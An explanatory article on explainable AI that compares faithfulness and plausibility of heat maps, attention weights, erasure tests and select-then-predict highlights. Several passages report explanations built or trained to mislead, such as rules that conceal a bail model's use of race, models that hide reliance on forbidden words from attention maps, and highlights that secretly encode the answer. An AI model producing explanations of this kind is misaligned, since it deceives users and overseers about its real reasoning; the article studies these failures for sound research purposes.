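# Can readable AI explanations be trusted? Faithfulness to the model and understanding by users

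## What a readable explanation claims, and where it can fail

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through millions or billions of learned weights and returns an answer, but nobody can tell why it gave that answer by reading the weights. Researchers therefore add something a person can read, such as coloured words, a marked passage or a sentence of justification. An explanation, in this broad sense, is anything people see as an account of why a model produced its output.

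Some of these explanations have legal force. A US lender that rejects a loan application must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the regulation and the purposes of the law behind it both require those reasons to be the real basis of the decision. Some lenders now use models whose workings nobody can inspect directly, and one US bank has proposed a procedure that picks the reasons by algorithm. An applicant may spend a year paying down a card or waiting out an old default because of such a notice, and that year is wasted if the reasons only sound reasonable.

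### One classifier, three kinds of explanation

The easiest system to explain is a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one of a few labels. For instance, a sentiment classifier takes in a customer review and returns a probability that the review is positive.

A heat map colours each word of the review according to how much it mattered to that probability. The strength of the colour represents a number called the word's saliency. A feature attribution method is any method that produces such numbers for the parts of an input. A highlight is cruder because it only marks some words as the ones that mattered and leaves the rest unmarked. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that researchers expect a highlight to be short and sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone would support the same label. Some researchers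 also want it to be comprehensive, so that the remaining words no longer support the label. In one of the review's examples, a film critic calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. The two quoted words are sufficient for a negative label, but they are not comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words also supports that label.

A written reason can use facts that are not in the input. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, one statement describes a race dog running on a track and the other describes a race dog running around his yard. The pair is labeled "contradiction", and the written reason is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that appears in neither statement. Language models now write such reasons themselves. A reason that a model writes for its own answer is called a self-explanation, and the step-by-step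 text it produces before answering is called reasoning text. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis on all of these forms, Sun (2026) argues that no single form serves every task.

Different forms of explanation make different claims. A heat map amounts to a numerical claim about every word, and a highlight to a claim about a set of words. It is much harder to say what a written reason claims. The sentence about race tracks is true of tracks and yards, but as an account of a model it would have to mean that the model used that fact. The sentence would read the same if the model had reached its label by a shortcut, for example because "yard" appeared often in contradictory pairs in its training data.

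### A full stop worth 0.25

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people read heat maps, uses the short review "Great service, thanks Don." Suppose Don's manager runs this review through a sentiment classifier, which returns a probability of 0.95 that it is positive. (The numbers are invented.) To find out which items mattered, the manager deletes one at a time, reruns the classifier and notes how far the probability falls. The score of item *i* is this fall, *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without *i*).

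| Text | Probability of "positive" | Score of the deleted item |
|---|---|---|
| Great service, thanks Don. | 0.95 | |
| service, thanks Don. | 0.60 | 0.35 for "Great" |
| Great service, thanks Don | 0.70 | 0.25 for the full stop |

A heat map that reports these scores gives "Great" a strong colour and the full stop a colour about seven-tenths as strong. This looks absurd because readers don't expect a full stop to make a review friendlier, and a manager who saw the map might ask for a better one. A second map that leaves the full stop pale looks sensible but misreports the scores.

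The map looks odd because the classifier really does rely on the full stop. Perhaps the happy customers in its training data punctuated more carefully than the angry ones. Much larger models have similar quirks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a comma from the input can change a language model's output. The odd-looking map is the one worth having, because it shows the manager that lukewarm customers who skip the full stop may be misclassified.

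Deletion is only one way to calculate the scores. Gradient methods calculate how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Shapley methods add the word to many different combinations of the other words and average the difference it makes. These methods measure different things, so two maps of the same review can disagree even when both show their scores correctly. Deletion scores for single items also may not add up to their combined effect. The scores for "Great" and the full stop sum to 0.60, but the probability without both need not be 0.35, because the model may treat the pair differently from either item alone. Sun makes the same criticism of single-word scores in fact-checking, where the important feature is often a match between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence.

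### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two maps of Don's review differ in both faithfulness and plausibility. Most later work uses the distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The map with the dark full stop is faithful but implausible, and the reverse is true of the map with the pale one.

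Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a separate text generator that writes reasons for a classifier's decisions. The generator is trained on reasons that people wrote, so it gets better at producing what a person would have written, but its training doesn't reward it for matching what the classifier did. For Don's review it might write "the customer praises the service and thanks a member of staff", and it could write the same sentence if the classifier had used only the full stop.

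In Jacovi and Goldberg's second example, which has higher stakes, a judge reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a situation close to the judge's. They asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations of it, and answered whether they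 would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that omitted race and gender and included jail terms and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is presumably a single student and the exact ratio means little, but the gap is far too wide for one or two answers to explain.

The misleading rules matched the model's output in 98.2% of test cases, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information as race and gender. This is a problem for definitions of faithfulness based on prediction, such as the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which says a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Researchers call an observer's success at this simulatability. The definition works for Don's review,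 because someone with the faithful map expects the probability to drop when the full stop is removed, while someone with the pale map expects it to stay near 0.95. For the bail model, the result depends on which inputs count as related. The misleading rules predict the model's output well for a new sample of ordinary defendants, but they would fail on pairs of defendants who differ only in race whenever the model treats the two differently.

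Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that any test of faithfulness depends on a decision about what the explanation claims and which comparisons bear on that claim, and that reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Somebody therefore has to state the claim before anybody can check it, but faithfulness is not a matter of taste. In the loan case, the form of the notice and the law behind it partly determine what the explanation claims. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so they recommend that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of seeking perfect faithfulness.

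Plausibility is far easier to measure than faithfulness, which is part of the problem. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a survey of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any other. The usual method counts the overlap between the model's highlighted words and the words that people marked, but this does not show whether the model relied on those words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot tell either, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. Recent experiments with image classifiers support their argument. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), training methods that made explanations more plausible improved their fidelity (another word for faithfulness)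 less consistently, and one method made models more robust against misleading shortcuts while measured fidelity fell.

### Three links

Faithfulness concerns how the explanation relates to the model, but a person still has to read the explanation and act on it. In the standard account, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), a good explanation helps users form a good mental model, or understanding of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They wisely introduced this account with the words "by hypothesis". Any of three steps can fail while the others hold: from model to explanation, from explanation to the reader's understanding, and from understanding to decision.

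An unfaithful explanation misrepresents the model, so it can mislead even a user who reads it correctly. Don's manager reads the pale map correctly, but her conclusion that the full stop played no part is false.

With the faithful map, she sees the dark full stop, takes it for a display glitch and concludes that the full stop played no part. She holds the same false belief as before, even though the explanation is now accurate. Understanding is what a reader comes to believe about the model from an explanation, and it may differ from what the explanation states. Schuff and colleagues raised this possibility about punctuation, and found that irrelevant features such as word length affect how important readers think a coloured word is. An explanation can also fail without causing a specific misreading. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes explanations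 that correspond to the model but still strike users as opaque or arbitrary, and warns that they can leave people with a false sense of having understood.

An implausible explanation can still be clear, so making explanations more plausible does not necessarily repair this link. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of an image classifier that tells bees from flies by the flowers in the picture. A heat map alone leaves the viewer unsure which feature it points to. Adding a line of text that names the flowers lets the viewer understand how the model reached "bee" and see that this is a poor way to identify an insect.

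The remaining link, from understanding to decision, can fail even when the reader fully understands the explanation. The manager may know that the classifier marks down reviews without a full stop and still accept its results because she has four hundred reviews to get through and little time. Or she may stop using the tool altogether, even for reviews where punctuation makes no difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical, or too remote from the user's task, to act on.

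### Reliance and warranted trust

Researchers who study the decision itself distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on a model's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines reliance as appropriate when people accept the system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice but to use it.

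More trust is not in itself an improvement. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as a belief that a system will keep a particular contract, such as giving correct labels or ignoring a defendant's race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. The paper imagines a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. The model may be good, since a company that can afford designers can often afford engineers. But the user's trust would not change if the engineers secretly made the model worse, so it is unwarranted even while the model performs well. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how good the model is, and measuring it again.

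Lakkaraju and Bastani in effect ran the reverse of that experiment. They kept the bail model the same and changed only the text the students read, and stated trust rose from 9.1% to 88%.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues write that an explanation can produce warranted trust if the reader understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the reader's prior idea of how such a decision should be made. One example they give of a prior is that a model should not base its decision on the number of commas in a text. By that standard, the faithful map of Don's review should make the manager trust the classifier less. The explanation would then have succeeded, because her distrust would be warranted.

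Appropriate reliance can rise without users getting better at telling good advice from bad. In the experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials, and participants used one of four interfaces, ranging from advice alone to separate advice for each type of input plus explanations. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% of trials with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest because participants followed the adviser more often, and the adviser was usually right. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups. Across all conditions, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but the richer interfaces did not improve it.

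*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* includes a theorem about the limits of convincing explanations. The theorem applies when a person's chance of accepting the AI's answer depends on how plausible the explanation looks. If explanations for wrong answers are as plausible as those for right ones, the person and the AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and the person accepts half of the AI's answers. Together they score 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75%. More persuasive explanations would raise acceptance, but even at 100% the pair would score only 80%, the same as the AI alone. The theorem leaves out people who reject an answer because they know better, which is a large omission in practice. But when readers can judge an answer only by its explanation, the way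 to exceed this limit is to make explanations look less plausible when the answer is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heat maps help users decide which answers to accept but have nothing to do with how the model reached them. The maps colour random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users accept the answers with the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. A manager used to that system would also be likely to misread a faithful one. The faithful map of Don's review colours the full stop dark, which she would take as a sign of a wrong answer, and she would reject a correct label.

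## Testing a heat map against the model: the dispute over attention

The heat map of Don's review shows what happens when somebody deletes a word, so anyone who can run the classifier can check the map by deleting the words again. Many heat maps published in the 2010s were harder to check because their colours came from attention weights, which are numbers inside the model.

A typical text classifier of that period had three parts. An encoder turned each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. An attention module then gave every hidden state a weight, and the weights were positive and summed to 1. The last part calculated the label from the weighted average. If *h*₁ is the hidden state at the first word and *α*₁ its weight, this average is

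*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + *α*₃*h*₃ + …

People coloured words with these weights because they required no extra computation, there was one for every word, and they looked like shares of responsibility. A weight of 0.6 on "Great" seems to mean that "Great" accounted for 60% of the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and admit that one of them had presented attention in the same way.

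The weights apply to hidden states, though, rather than directly to words. Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads the text forwards and backwards and carries information along. The hidden state at "Great" therefore also contains information about "service", "thanks" and perhaps the full stop.

### Moving the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and a different set of weights should produce a different output. They tested both predictions on text classification, question answering and a task about pairs of sentences.

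For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with rankings by gradient scores and deletion scores. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention and gradients agreed at 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, and at only about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. When the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both. This is what we would expect if attention and gradients disagree because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words.

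In the second test, they randomly shuffled each text's attention weights a hundred times and kept the rest of the model fixed. The output often barely changed, even when a single word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one film review containing the words "what a waste of time", the model's own weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. Someone who saw the second heat map would conclude that "was" had made the review negative.

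Hospital records were an exception. When the model predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, moving the attention weights changed the output greatly, probably because a few words in such summaries are enough to identify the diagnosis.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the results on agreement convincing but objected to the second test. In a trained model, the attention module calculates the weights from the text, and the other parts have adapted to it during training. Jain and Wallace bypassed this module and set the weights themselves, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any working model would produce those weights. In addition, the average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave that number.

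Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on six of the datasets. The simplest was to train the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball messages. Attention can hardly explain the decisions of a model that does almost as well without it, so they dropped both datasets. Next they trained the same model from several random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the strange weights that Jain and Wallace found there are weaker evidence than they seemed.

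The third test fixed the flaw they had criticized. They trained a complete second model, an "adversary", to match the first model's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb the adversary was as accurate as the original, and its outputs differed by 0.014 on average. The distance between the two sets of weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Models with similar outputs but different attention do exist, but their attention could not differ from the original's nearly as much as the hand-set weights did before the predictions changed.

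Finally, they gave the attention weights to a much simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. Good weights should help such a model by indicating which words matter most.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
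| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

*F1 scores of the simple model, from Wiegreffe and Pinter.*

On every dataset, the original weights worked better than those the simple model learned for itself. The adversary's weights made the simple model perform worse on both kinds of film text. They did fine on the anaemia data, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to the adversary's weights being closer to the originals there.

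Trained attention is clearly not arbitrary. But this last experiment shows that the weights are useful to a different model, and a heat map is supposed to show what the original model relied on. The adversary supports Jain and Wallace on that point, since users of either model would get nearly the same answers but see different words highlighted. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the dispute, describes a more troubling case in which researchers trained models to put little attention on a list of forbidden words while still demonstrably using those words, more or less as Lakkaraju and Bastani did with the bail model.

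### Three assumptions

The two sides disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what would count as a failure. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests of faithfulness then in use and identified three underlying assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A tester who accepts it can reject an explanation method by finding two models with the same outputs but different explanations, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their adversary. If the explanation is a set of rules that can make predictions, the tester can also count how often their predictions match the model's. The assumption fails when different reasoning leads to the same predictions, as with the bail model and its misleading rules.

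If two models reach the same answers in different ways, faithful explanations of them should differ. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses this idea to test explanations of alternative models for the same task. When the explanations rank different features highest, it checks whether each model reacts more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. If so, the disagreement counts in favour of the explanations.

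The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives very different explanations for two near-identical inputs with the same output is then unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg class Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights under this assumption, because it produced different explanations for the same decision on the same text. The assumption is better for rejecting a method than for approving one, since approval would mean checking an enormous number of inputs. It is also hard to apply to language, because a tester can brighten every pixel of a photograph slightly but can't make an equally slight change to a sentence. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) discusses a test that compares explanations of the same text in two languages, and objects that the model may have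 learned different shortcuts in each. Faithful explanations would then differ, and the test would score them lower.

Heat maps rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Without it, it makes no sense to give each word its own score, or to check the scores by deleting the top words and seeing whether the output changes. The assumption fails for a phrase like "not bad" in a review, where neither word makes a fixed contribution to how positive the review is, because each changes the other's effect.

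### Deleting words and keeping words

Tests that delete words are called erasure tests, and the two most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

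comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the model stays nearly as confident with nothing else. (The name is unfortunate: a lower "sufficiency" means a more sufficient highlight.)

Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" a 0.96 probability of being negative. Three possible highlights might score as follows, using invented numbers.

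| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold", "rude" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| "rude" | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| "soup", "waiter" | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The first highlight does well on both measures and the last does badly on both. The middle one, "rude", is nearly enough by itself, but removing it makes little difference because "cold" is still there. Either complaint is enough for this classifier, so the effect of removing one word depends on whether the other is present. If deleting "cold" alone lowered the score by 0.09, a map of single-word deletions would show both words as pale, at 0.09 for "cold" and 0.08 for "rude", although deleting both lowers it by 0.56.

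A heat map has no clear cutoff between highlighted words and the rest, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in stages and averaged the results. They compared attention, gradients and random scores with LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. On comprehensiveness, LIME came first on six of the seven datasets and attention on none. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037, against 0.034 for random scores and 0.212 for LIME. But attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked on five of the seven datasets, and attention maps were apparently popular in part because they looked right.

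These comparisons are reasonably fair because every method was tested on the same model. Comparing scores between models can mislead, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* with two toy models. Each model adds up the contributions of four features, which are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 when all the features are present, and an explanation that reports these contributions is perfectly faithful. When the features are removed one by one, the most important first, the first model's output has fallen by 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's has fallen by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation looks more faithful only because its model relies on fewer features.

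The best possible score also depends on how a model combines features. In another pair of toy models, it was 0.6 when either of two features was enough, as with the soup and the waiter, and 0.925 when the model needed both. For two real language models on the same dataset, the best possible score averaged 0.3 and 0.8, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared models by such scores. They recommend rescaling each score between the worst and best possible for that model and text, and this can change which model ranks as the most faithful.

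### Text that nobody would write

Deleting "cold" and "rude" leaves "The soup was and the waiter was". A classifier trained on customer reviews has probably never processed anything like it. Its confidence might fall from 0.96 to 0.40 because the two complaints are gone, or because its output on broken sentences is more or less arbitrary. The comprehensiveness score would be the same in either case. Keeping only the highlighted words has the same problem, because "cold rude" is also unlike most customer reviews.

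Researchers call such fragments out-of-distribution inputs because they are unlike the inputs in the training data. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, say that the model is unlikely to handle these fragments as it handled the full sentence, so a test built on them may mislead.

One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the words already removed, so that gaps become normal input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* lists the drawbacks. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the result describes the new model, not the one in use. It can also make a good explanation look wrong. If half the angry reviews complain about both cold soup and a rude waiter, a retrained classifier can rely on "cold" once "rude" is removed, and the test will wrongly suggest that "rude" never mattered.

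A gentler remedy is to blank words at random instead of cutting the top-scoring ones outright. In the test of sufficiency, a word with a higher score is more likely to stay. Huang and Chan noticed that a method that gives many words high scores therefore keeps more of the text, which improves its result. In their trial on IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words of a review on average, while the established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random scores beat all six established methods on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for the best of them, which shows that the test was broken. Huang and Chan repaired it by adjusting the scores until every method keeps the same expected share of the words, though they accept that a text with blanked words may still differ from anything a person would write.

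### How faithful, and for what

Every method that Jacovi and Goldberg examined had failed in some case, and they expected this to continue. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so the two must differ on some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one for any method, and the field learns very little from another published counterexample. In 2026, Sun still describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations.

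The argument works against an explanation that claims to give the model's whole reasoning, but it is weaker against one that claims less. The deletion map of Don's review leaves out nearly everything about the classifier, but each number on it correctly measures the effect of deleting one item. Most people who look at a heat map take it to mean more than that, so the argument still applies in practice.

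Under the graded approach that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, a method could get separate grades for a model and task, for a region of inputs, or even for a single input. Jain and Wallace's results could be graded this way. Attention agreed with gradient scores far better in the simple encoder than in the BiLSTM, and better on hospital records than on messages about sport. In the diabetes task, the attention weights mattered much more for patients the model labelled diabetic than for the rest. "Attention is not explanation" is a fair summary for BiLSTMs in general, but it is too harsh for some of these cases.

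*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a graded definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a particular model, set of input changes, and tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Gradient scores fail the first condition because they describe the effect of a tiny change to the input, while readers imagine a word being removed. Deletion scores for an ordinary classifier fail the second because its training didn't cover inputs with words deleted. The definition is demanding, since the model has to be trained with the test in mind, but it makes clear what an attribution must do to pass.

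### Attribution for language models now

The original dispute was about small classifiers with one attention module. Today's language models are Transformers, which have many attention modules, called heads, in each of many layers, so they have no single set of attention weights to display. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can help explain closed ones, found attention uninformative about whether a piece of the input pushes the model towards its answer or away from it (signed attribution).

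Erasure tests are still used in almost their original form. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to measure how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from a prompt, in order of importance, and measures how fast the probability of the model's output drops. Its new method won all 40 comparisons in one set of tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. This is strong evidence that the method finds sentences whose removal disturbs the output, but weaker evidence about how the model used them, because the oddness of a prompt with several sentences blanked out may itself disturb the output.

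The tests do not agree very well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, says that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One check is whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a neutral baseline. Some methods guarantee that sum by construction, so they pass even if they divide it badly among the words.

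Huang and Chan used their repaired test to compare eight methods on two language models. Random scores came last on sufficiency for both models, as they should. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat attention on one model and plain gradients on the other. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method led on sufficiency for both.

Heat maps are easier to test when we already know which text the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built such cases in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They asked a model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answered "Newport" from memory. Then they gave it a false passage that puts the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a faithful heat map should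 highlight the passage. They used four datasets of this kind and five language models with up to about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Sun and colleagues measured how much the scores of the top five words reduce the uncertainty about whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Deletion scores typically removed about 20% of this uncertainty. Attention from the model's last layer removed about 9%, as did integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method. The most reliable method overall was MechLight, which the researchers had adapted themselves. It searches every layer for the head that does most to favour the chosen answer over its rival, and displays that head's attention weights. Attention was therefore useful once the researchers had checked which head mattered for the answer.

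The erasure tests would not have picked out MechLight so clearly. On one dataset of long passages with Qwen2.5-7B, MechLight came last of the four methods on comprehensiveness and first on sufficiency. Ordinary attention was nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage, yet it came first on comprehensiveness there, and last with another model, Pythia-6.9B.

None of the four methods was reliable enough for long documents. When Sun and colleagues supplied two long passages, deletion scores and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one and both attention methods the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. Two standard heat maps could therefore trace the same answer to different documents. Sun and colleagues could not say whether the methods cause this or the models themselves treat early and late text differently.

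## Highlights that are faithful by construction and still mislead

The tests so far check whether an explanation fits a finished model. Some researchers instead build the classifier so that the highlight has to be faithful. Their models pick a few words from the text and then classify it from those words alone, so there should be no need to check afterwards whether anything else mattered.

### A classifier that sees only the highlight

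A select-then-predict model has two components. The selector, *m*ₛ, reads the text *x* and gives every word a 1 (keep) or a 0 (hide). This string of ones and zeros is the highlight. The predictor, *m*ₚ, receives the words marked 1, with blanks where the others were, and returns a label. The whole model is

*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

where ⊙ multiplies the two strings item by item, so that a word times 1 stays and a word times 0 disappears. If the selector returns 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 for "Great", "service", "thanks", "Don" and the full stop, the predictor has to judge Don's review from "Great" and "thanks".

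*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits the design to a 2016 paper by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. In their version, the selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and training draws a highlight at random from those probabilities. Training then adjusts both components to make the correct label more likely, without examples of which words to choose. Penalties keep the highlight short and discourage scattered words, because people have to read it.

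Researchers counted these highlights as faithful because the highlighted text is provably the predictor's only input. The predictor also trains on fragments, so the design avoids the problem that broken sentences cause in erasure tests. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) lists three uses for such highlights. Someone disputing a decision could object that the model ignored an important passage. A developer could tell whether an error came from selecting the wrong words or from misinterpreting the right ones. A person seeking advice could trust the model less if it had marked only punctuation.

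All three uses depend on the hidden words having played no part in the decision. The design guarantees only that those words did not reach the predictor. The selector still processes every word, and it is usually a neural network as opaque as the classifier it was meant to replace.

### Answers hidden in the pattern

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee means little if the selector does the classifying. In its hypothetical example, the selector first runs an ordinary black-box classifier on the whole review, then highlights the first word if the result is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor would receive "Great" for Don's review and "The soup" for the complaint about cold soup, and would only need to count the words. The model is as accurate as the black box inside it, and the highlight is still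 the predictor's only input.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of highlight a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a way the reader would not expect. The answer may be in the position or number of the marked words. It may also be in an arbitrary code, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or in the absence of evidence for the other classes.

To test whether this is possible in real models, they trained a separate classifier to predict the original model's decisions from the ones and zeros alone, without any words. For the 2016 design, it predicted correctly 59.7% of the time on film-review sentences from SST-2 (chance is 50%), 41.4% on news stories from AGNews, which cover four topics (chance is 25%), and 69.1% on IMDb reviews. For FRESH, a later method that trains the two components separately, it was correct 52.2% of the time on SST-2 and 35.4% on AGNews.

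Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing guarantees the pattern is ignored, not that the predictor uses it. A selector that simply picks out real opinion words could produce a similar result. If disappointed critics tend to save their verdict for the last line, the highlights will fall later in negative reviews, and the pattern will predict the label even though the predictor reads only the words. The ones and zeros also reveal the length of the text.

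In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and predictor together on handwritten digits and allowed the selector a single pixel per image. The model was right 96% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so this accuracy is hard to explain unless the selector recognises the digit and picks a different position for each one, which lets the predictor identify the digit from the pixel's position.

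They also proved that such codes are optimal in some settings. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and training penalises longer highlights, then the optimal jointly trained model selects at most one feature. The penalty meant to make highlights easy to read therefore favours such codes.

The two components can also arrive at a code by accident. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) includes an admittedly cherry-picked example in which the selector highlighted only a full stop in a favourable review of a beer's appearance. Unlike the customers in Don's case, these reviewers need not have punctuated positive and negative reviews differently. Suppose the selector, early in training, happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive",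 which rewards the selector for picking more of them from positive reviews, and so on.

In one experiment, a selector picked a tenth of each review without regard to the label, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real opinion. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so much of it may be memorisation.

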